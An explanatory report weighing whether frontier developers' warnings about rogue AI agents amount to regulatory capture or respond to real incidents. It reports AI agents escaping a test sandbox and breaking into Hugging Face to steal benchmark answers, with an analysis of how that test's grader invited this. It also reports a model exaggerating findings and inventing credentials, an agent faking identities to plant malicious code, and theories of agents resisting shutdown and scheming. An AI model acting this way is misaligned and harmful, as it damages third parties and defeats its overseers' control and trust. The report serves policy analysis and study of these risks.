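# Are warnings about rogue AI agents a bid for regulatory capture or a response to real incidents?

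## What the dispute is about

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the breach while it was testing their hacking ability. Two days after that, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working "kill switch". In the same week, critics were accusing OpenAI and its rival Anthropic of using talk of danger to win rules that would hold back their competitors.

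The accusation of regulatory capture arose separately from the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes how the two companies had been warning policymakers about powerful models that anyone can download, and how critics called the resulting scrutiny a route to regulatory capture. The two stories then merged into one argument about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies warn that agents can act outside human control, and they ask governments for rules. Some people see the warnings as a sales strategy, while others see them as a fair description of things that have happened.

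### Agents, and the word "rogue"

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. The model works in a loop. It reads the task and writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This can go on for hours. The person who set the goal may look only at the end product, so the steps in between may happen without anyone approving or even seeing them.

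In this report, rogue behaviour means an agent doing something harmful or forbidden that neither its developer nor its user asked for. An agent can go rogue without being conscious or malicious. OpenAI had asked its models to find and exploit security holes inside a sandbox, a test computer system that its builders mean to keep apart from the outside world, but it had not asked them to attack another company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) applies the word "rogue" to the case in roughly this sense, because the agents entered Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) likewise stresses that no one had specifically authorised what the agents did.

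Many people object to the word "rogue", including some who accept the facts of the incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. It also counts three major incidents of agents evading containment. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins goes further, arguing that the agents did things their makers had neither expected nor restricted, and that calling this "rogue" excuses the companies.

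The point about responsibility is a good one, since people at OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced refusals and built the sandbox. But "not restricted" fits the July case badly. According to OpenAI, the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the one piece of software that connected them to anything. By that account the models were restricted, even if the restriction turned out to be weak. Higgins was writing in late September, after OpenAI had reported further cases, and the objection may fit some of those better. The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July, but it does appear in press coverage, such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and in the remarks of the congressman who sponsored the kill-switch bill.

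"Rogue" is a much weaker term than "loss of control", and people who use them interchangeably end up arguing about different things. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Nothing that happened in July meets that definition. The models' parameters stayed on OpenAI's own computers throughout, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model involved. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, 2026) offers a finer scale with four levels. Agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments. Full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from within remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close.

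### What a developer can still do after release

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its servers, and customers send requests to the model through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

After release, the developer of a closed model can still ban a customer, add a filter, patch a safeguard or withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer who releases the weights can no longer revoke access, update the guardrails or prevent misuse, as Axios summarises it. Supporters of open weights agree that the developer loses this control but see that as the advantage, because no single company then decides who may use a model or for what.

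David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argues that once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, an American firm can run and retrain the model on its own machines without sending any data to China (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*). Two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, have built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in this way.

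A rule that looks neutral can therefore burden some companies more than others. A duty to be able to shut a model down is easy to meet for a company that holds the only copy, but may be impossible for one whose model thousands of people have downloaded, if the rule covers those copies.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The modern theory goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, from 1971. Stigler's thesis was that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that the regulation works mainly for its benefit. (The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note.)

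Stigler argued that a business might want to be regulated because rules can keep out competitors. An industry with political power could ask for cash instead, but new firms would rush in to share it, so a rule that keeps them out is worth more. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough influence to seek control over entry, as well as rules against substitutes for its product, as butter producers did against margarine. In the present dispute, critics see open-weight models as the substitute that such rules would restrict.

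The article's main example is trucking. In the early 1930s railways were losing freight to trucks, and every US state limited how much a truck could weigh. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat. For four-wheel trucks, those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The limits therefore reflected both a real concern about road damage and the railways' interests.

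Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the literature and distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. As of July 2026, the United States had no federal framework for AI and so hardly any agency to capture. Anyone who accuses AI companies of capture there is therefore mostly using the broad sense.

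Capture can enter at several points:

- **In the legislature.** The advantage is written into the statute itself. Stigler's truck limits were mostly of this kind.
- **In the agency.** A sound law passes, and the body that applies it drifts towards the industry's view. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the new federal railway commission, since it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. The kill-switch bill would leave an agency to decide which companies and models it covers, so this route could open later.
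- **Through information.** Officials depend on facts that only the industry holds. Dal Bó covers models in which a regulator stands between the legislature and a firm that knows more than either, and ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, uses the label "epistemological capture" for control over the information on which policy rests. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own network, the company has the logs.

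Regulatory capture can occur even when some supporters of a rule are sincere. Bruce Yandle described how in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he wrote in 1983 as executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier government post reviewing proposed regulations, Yandle had expected industry to welcome an economist who wanted to strike out costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid of losing them. His explanation was that groups with different motives can support the same rule. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drink, and bootleggers support those laws because they sell drink on Sundays. Such coalitions work best when they can draw on a real public concern. Finding a bootlegger in the coalition does not settle whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

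Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this tradition to AI. Dickinson argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that a badly designed rule tends to favour established firms because its benefits are concentrated while its costs are spread across many people. Dickinson would rely on the general law of harm, fraud and contract instead of new statutes.

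The theory has a known weakness: it is very easy to confirm, because every regulation makes somebody better off. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture from motive or benefit alone. They ask instead for an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to cause part of it.

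They also count it as capture when firms weaken or block a rule the public needs. They call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades. The charge of capture can therefore apply to lobbying against AI rules as well as lobbying for them.

### Three questions, often asked as one

"It's regulatory capture" and "it's a response to real incidents" sound like rival answers to a single question. They mostly answer different ones.

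Whether the incidents are real has to be judged from logs, forensic work and outside investigations, and it is still disputed. In *Going rogue*, Olle Haggstrom considers the July intrusion the clearest warning shot so far; he was writing partly about an article whose headline flatly denied that the models had gone rogue. The companies' motives for speaking about the incidents are best judged by their conduct, especially when it goes against their own interests. Who would benefit from the resulting rules depends on what the rules require, which firms they cover and how much compliance would cost.

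Drug approval shows how loosely the motive for supporting a rule, the danger it addresses and its effect on competitors are connected. The economist Sam Peltzman, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), observes that American rules requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective carry heavy costs, which large established firms bear far more easily than small innovators. Suppose a large drug maker had campaigned for those rules. Whether it feared for patients, wanted its small rivals gone, or both, dangerous drugs would be equally dangerous and the small rivals would face the same costs.

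So a rule could favour Anthropic even if agents do behave badly. Proof that an agent broke into Hugging Face would not establish that a particular bill is a sensible remedy, or that its backers are acting in good faith. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a charge of capture would need evidence about the companies' intentions and the effect of the rules. It would also need some estimate of how large the danger is, because without one we can't tell which rules would serve the public interest.

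### Who is arguing, and what they sell

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and compete hard for the same customers. Axios notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, but Anthropic had released none by the end of July, according to Mike Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Google, the third leading developer, sells closed models and publishes smaller open-weight ones.

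On the other side, Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the intrusion that safety "will be solved in the open". Nvidia, which organised an industry letter defending open weights that July, sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more companies run them. Start-ups such as Cursor get a capable base model without paying to train one. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, gain a foothold in Western markets. Academic researchers want models whose inner workings they can examine, and would lose a lot if access to the Chinese ones ended.

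US officials are on both sides of the dispute. Sacks, a venture capitalist before joining the administration, said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones, although, as Axios noted, there were no detailed American safety standards.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the kill-switch bill in Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes praise for it from two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Neither group sells AI models, and they are the closest in this dispute to Yandle's Baptists, though they also have an interest in being heard, and a summer of alarming news helps with that. Lieu has since become chair of the House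 Democratic caucus and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), wanted the bill passed before the new Congress was seated.

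## The case that the warnings serve the leading companies

The charge of regulatory capture is a chain of claims, and the links differ in kind:

1. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their agents do.
2. They tell the public and lawmakers that agents are dangerous.
3. Lawmakers, who have little means of checking, accept the danger as grounds for new rules.
4. Those rules require audits, tests or licences that a company with billions in revenue can pay for and a start-up cannot.
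5. Developers of open-weight models cannot comply with some of the duties at any price, because they have no way to recall a model after release.
6. The leading companies foresee all of this, and it is why they issue the warnings.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims and are largely correct, although the victim of a rogue agent can also hold evidence, as Hugging Face did in July. Step 3 is a claim about how lawmakers decide, and it has to be checked case by case. Steps 4 and 5 are forecasts about rules, and whether they hold depends on the wording of the law. Step 4 fails if the law exempts small companies, and step 5 fails if it covers only models still under their developer's control.

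Only step 6 concerns motive. Nobody outside the companies can observe their motives directly, so critics infer them, usually from the fact that the companies would gain.

Anthropic's proposals give step 5 some support. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and wrote that the release of any that failed should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If this rule is taken literally, Anthropic could obey it but Moonshot could not, even if Amodei is entirely right about the danger.

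Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, does not go as far as step 6. He thinks the harm to open models may be unintended, which could easily happen if people who work only with closed models draft rules with those models in mind. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent to call something capture, so Lambert's version would not qualify, though the developers of open models would be no better off.

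### From a licensing proposal to an espionage report

The accusation first became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI models above a capability threshold and could revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. He added that the rules should leave room for smaller companies and open-source projects. Senator Dick Durbin expressed surprise that a large company was pleading for regulation. To people who knew Stigler's theory, the proposal looked like an incumbent asking the state to control entry to its market.

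Nine days later, according to Brookings, Altman was in a dispute with the European Union over its pending AI law. He said that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail, and Altman soon said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Critics concluded that OpenAI supported regulation only in the abstract. The episode is weak evidence about motive, though, because a company can sincerely want one rule and object to another.

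That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. Many later versions of the charge follow this outline. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 percent rated its benefits as high, a level of real public worry that bootleggers in AI could exploit.

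Critics on the left thought that OpenAI was asking for too little. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, observed that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation. It wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, for example, or for models above a particular threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Andreessen and West both call this self-serving regulation, but they would want opposite changes to the same bill, because he worried that strict rules would shut out newcomers and she worried that loose rules would leave the companies' current business alone.

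By 2025 the main target of this accusation was Anthropic. In June of that year Amodei wrote a newspaper essay against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In reply, *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that readers should be sceptical whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. That scepticism is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the article infers Amodei's motive directly from who would benefit.

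David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this argument in October 2025. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark recalled seeing frightening shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures. Sacks replied that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

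An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quoted Sacks with approval and accused Anthropic of making it harder for competitors to follow it by supporting new liability costs, disclosure laws and bans on exporting advanced chips. Amodei replied to Sacks within days that the California law Anthropic had endorsed exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption removes most of step 4, at least for that law. It doesn't affect step 6, because a company can misjudge what will help it or back a mild law in the hope of a stricter one.

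In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, its AI model, to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the job into small requests that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. It also admitted that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

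Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm and called for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated.

In this case people misused an AI agent that did what they wanted, so the agent was not rogue. The model was also closed, which makes the case odd evidence for restricting open ones. Anthropic could fairly reply that it was able to notice the campaign and ban the accounts only because the traffic ran through its own service, and that nobody would be watching an open-weight model running on the attackers' own machines.

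LeCun also had some basis for the word "dubious". Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Step 1 of the chain fits this case well, because outsiders had to rely on the company for most of the story.

### The charge in 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly campaigned for disclosure. Amodei explained in June 2026 that nobody had known enough about the risks in 2025 to write good rules, and that early legislation might have burdened developers while missing the real dangers. So Anthropic backed state laws that make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and expected lawmakers to use that information to write narrower rules. Disclosure laws also reduce the advantage described in step 1, since they make companies share what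 they know. The power to block a release is much stronger, and Amodei's call for it gave critics more grounds to allege regulatory capture.

Some of those who made the charge were still inferring the companies' motives from their commercial interests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that a man with so much money at stake in the AI race deserves some scepticism when he asks for aggressive regulation, and that the rules would probably entrench Anthropic. The New Republic, on the left, compared the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI with the climate pledges of oil companies. It argued that oil firms had pledged to cut emissions partly because they feared governments would force them to, and partly because some of the work, such as storing carbon underground, suited their business. Governments never did force them, and the firms dropped most of the plans. But the magazine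 conceded that Amodei, at least, may believe the frightening things he says.

In July Sacks moved to a narrower argument about whether US officials should treat Chinese models as products of intellectual property theft. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, he said on the *All-In* podcast that the allegations were unproven, and that a "tainted" label would scare off the American developers who build on the models and "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". The investor Brad Gerstner, who runs Altimeter Capital, was also among the accusers that month. This version of the charge barely depends on whether agents go rogue, because it concerns who may use a model.

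Sacks repeated the accusation in August, on an episode with the investor Gavin Baker. Fortune (2026) reports that Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Amodei, who rarely uses X, posted a response there. Such second-hand remarks are poor evidence, but they show that critics suspect Anthropic of imagining a future in which it and the US government decide who gets the most powerful AI.

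Then in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices and staff badges to verify the slowdown. He named METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, as a suitable evaluator. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Amodei also wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies or at least made them possible.

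Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" and that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. If they still insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

Sacks's test would not distinguish sincere warnings from self-serving ones. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals who don't, and the danger stays much the same. A frightened executive would therefore want a rule that bound everyone, but so would one who wanted a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, agree with Sacks about the antitrust request, which they call a ruse, but they still want safety talks to take place and set out how to structure them.

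The conservative commentator Erick Erickson made the most detailed recent version of the charge in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He compared AI regulation to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes and that in forty years never approved a new major, or "trunk," airline. Amodei, he noted, had asked for transparency and outside audits but not product liability. An audit is a fixed cost. If one costs $2 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.02 percent of it, and a start-up with revenue of $5 million pays 40 percent. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would fall hardest on the companies with the most customers.

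That is a good argument about cost, and it gives a reason to watch which remedies a company leaves out. But Erickson treats Anthropic's silence on liability as evidence of capture, while the earlier writer in the Washington Examiner treated its support for new liability costs the same way. If both count as evidence, no position on liability would have cleared the company.

Erickson also predicted that Anthropic would clear an approval process based on model size and that start-ups would not. Size thresholds usually have the opposite effect, because they exempt developers whose models fall below them. He considered Meta the most exposed rival, but Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and can afford any audit. If such rules hurt Meta, it would be because its models are open (step 5), not because of the cost.

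Much of the rest of the column is about funding. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, also fund a large part of the AI safety movement, and Erickson concluded that Anthropic's owners are paying for the campaign to have Anthropic regulated. The links are real, but both men were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. The order of events is equally consistent with people who were already worried about AI investing in a company whose founders shared that worry.

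Joe Lonsdale's criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry because he has invested in Anthropic. Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, told a Reuters event in September that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce an oligopoly with control over policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He was objecting to people close to the two companies who fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. If those rules would entrench Anthropic, he was arguing against the value of his own shares, which gives his criticism some extra weight. But his investment firm also backs other technology companies, so his interests are mixed. Lonsdale still said that "safety is a real thing" and that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic.

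### Two remedies for the same complaint

Critics who agree about the companies' motives can want opposite policies from the government. Sacks's answer to captured regulation is less regulation. He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the network summed up his position in its headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Under product liability, a company can sell a product without anyone's permission, but if the product injures someone, the victim can sue and a court decides what the company owes.

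The journalist Timothy Noah wants the government to regulate AI, but with someone other than the regulated companies writing the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), he called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

So Sacks would act after the harm, through the courts, while Noah would have public rules in place before it. Liability suits a case like the intrusion at Hugging Face, where a known victim can claim for a loss, but it suits a catastrophe badly, because a company can't pay more in damages than everything it owns. It could also be hard to apply to open-weight models, since a court would have to decide whether to blame the original developer or whoever modified the model. Europe will soon provide some evidence, because its strict product-liability rules start to apply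 on 9 December 2026. Under those rules, a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

Step 1 makes Noah's remedy difficult. Dickinson describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, most of whom, in AI, work for the dominant firms. Officials could avoid this by hiring their own experts and paying for independent tests, but that takes money and time.

### What researchers have found

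In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society*, University of Bonn philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that three features make AI and other high-technology industries especially prone to capture. The technology changes fast, so rules go out of date and officials keep needing new advice. The companies know far more than the regulator, and a few firms hold most of the money and computing power. Metcalf's argument concerns the industry's susceptibility to capture. The three features would be present whether a company asked for a rule out of fear or greed, or wanted to weaken one.

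The best evidence on how AI companies influence policy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, as congressional staff, academics or members of think tanks and advocacy groups, and four of the interviews were with people at European or British think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

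| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
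| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping what journalists report | 7 |

Agenda-setting and information management do matter, as the capture reading predicts, but the experts interviewed mostly described companies using them to oppose regulation. For instance, companies told officials that rules would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured when they were interviewed.

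Only three of the experts interviewed discussed the idea that companies use policy to hold back competitors, which is the core of the charge against Anthropic and OpenAI, and two of them played it down. One said AI developers had not yet found a way to make money from their products and so were not trying to protect them from competition. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, because few companies can afford to enter anyway.

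Both reasons are weaker now. OpenAI and Anthropic have large businesses to protect, and a start-up no longer has to pay for that training run if it can build on an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A rule that removed access to such models would restore the billion-dollar barrier. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience, so the counts show what a group of informed people were thinking about in early 2024 but can't establish what the companies want in 2026.

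Wei and colleagues heard several explanations for why a company might ask to be regulated. Some companies may really put public safety first. A large company may support a rule because it makes a rival's unpopular behaviour look worse. Or it may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors' costs rise but its own don't. The last explanation comes closest to step 4, and it doesn't require the company to exaggerate anything.

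They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, whether or not anyone had bad intentions. By that definition, the accidental harm Lambert describes could count as capture if losing open models would be bad for the public on balance. Much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic is "doing regulatory capture" comes from people using different definitions.

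Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some people who alleged capture, including Andreessen, LeCun and Hugging Face's Delangue, whose accusations seemed to serve their own interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that licensing would burden, and LeCun worked for the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. These interests do not make the critics wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests has the same reason to discount the critics' accusations.

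A larger study of news coverage had results similar to those of the interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them by hand, and found 249 instances. They also recorded how companies and officials justified their actions, most often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest is at stake. Counts from news articles depend on what journalists chose to cover, and the researchers say they did not measure how much capture takes place. Still, Sacks and others who accuse Anthropic of capture use much the same arguments about innovation and the national interest to oppose new rules.

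## The case that the warnings follow from what agents have done

Defenders of the warnings make four arguments. Researchers predicted this kind of behaviour before there was an AI industry to protect, and people outside the companies give the same warnings now. The incidents embarrassed and endangered the companies involved, which makes them poor advertising. A claim may also be true even if a company profits from it.

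### Predictions made before the incidents

The oldest predictions come from theory. The investor Tunguz, writing about the July intrusion, cites Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out the idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, help a capable agent reach almost any final goal, so it may take them even though nobody asked it to. Omohundro argued, for example, that without special precautions a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines, copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

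Omohundro and Bostrom made their warnings before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so they were not protecting a frontier developer's product. Events have matched part of the prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other machines and used stolen credentials to do well on a test. Nothing in the accounts of the intrusion suggests that they resisted a shutdown or copied their weights elsewhere. Omohundro also set no deadline, so his prediction can come true but can never be proved wrong.

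*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, was more specific about why agents would misbehave. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Early language models learned mainly by predicting the next word of human text, and many people concluded that they had no goals to pursue too far. *AI 2027* argued that this would change once companies also trained models as agents. Rewarding them for success at coding, hacking and other tasks would make them tend to pursue success by means the developers had not intended.

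This fairly describes what happened in July, when the models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. But Alexander is judging his own forecast, and he lists several facts that make the case less alarming. A hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and models had been cheating on tests for years.

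The test's design may also explain much of the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes an analysis by David Spies. ExploitGym gives a model a known security flaw to use in attacking a system, and a second AI model decides whether the solution was the intended one. A model that finds two ways in has to guess which one will count, and stealing the answers removes the need to guess. That fits the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but it also means a better test might have prevented the attack.

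Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In March 2025 he urged researchers to start looking for a subtler problem, scheming, "in the wild". In an interview with Wiblin that December, he explained that an agent whose goals differed from its user's might scheme by pretending to share the user's goals until it had what it needed. The July agents don't clearly fit that description. As far as the Institute for Security and Technology can tell, they were fixed on completing their task and had no broader goal.

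After the intrusion, Hobbhahn said that nobody had intended the attack, no human was in the loop and it did real harm (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). He took it as clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to make such agents fully safe. The case supports that general point better than it supports his account of scheming.

Hobbhahn has also been open about how poorly his field predicts. In July 2025 he reported that Apollo's tests for the precursors of scheming were of limited use in predicting the results of its tests for scheming itself. That November, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) warned that lawmakers had to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" meant.

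Other researchers were harsher. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with the old attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement and then failed because researchers were biased, used weak methods and never settled what would count as evidence. It recommends fewer anecdotes and proper control conditions. Part of this criticism does not apply to the July intrusion, because investigators can establish a break-in without deciding what a model intended. But the intrusion is a single case with no control condition, and nobody knows whether the same models would have attacked with the usual safeguards on.

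The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that brings officials and technology companies together, rehearsed for such a crisis more than a year ahead. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025, in which participants played US agencies such as the CIA and foreign powers such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. After a second exercise in June, the institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

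The less dramatic parts of that scenario came true. The trouble began at a frontier developer, the first information was ambiguous, and OpenAI failed to notice for days. The foreign plot and the Chinese breakthrough did not happen. The exercise was not a forecast, but these events support the institute's conclusion about monitoring.

Other organisations had been preparing as well. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, urged developers and governments to build stronger safety cultures. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) described exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. It came out on 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

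In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology tried to make its warnings easier to check by publishing *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The report lists seven behaviours to watch for, including deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without authorisation, and ranks the danger from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. The institute conceded in the report that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. In August it placed the summer's incidents at Level 2.

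The scale's criteria leave room for different ratings. According to the February report, all seven behaviours had already appeared somewhere in experiments, academic research and deployed products, and several research findings about the same behaviour are enough for Level 2. By those criteria the world may have reached Level 2 before July. The criteria for Level 4 include three or more behaviours converging in one case. The institute found three in a case from British government tests, in which an agent invented online identities to push malicious code into an open-source project. Someone who thinks meeting one criterion is enough could therefore rate the same summer Level 4.

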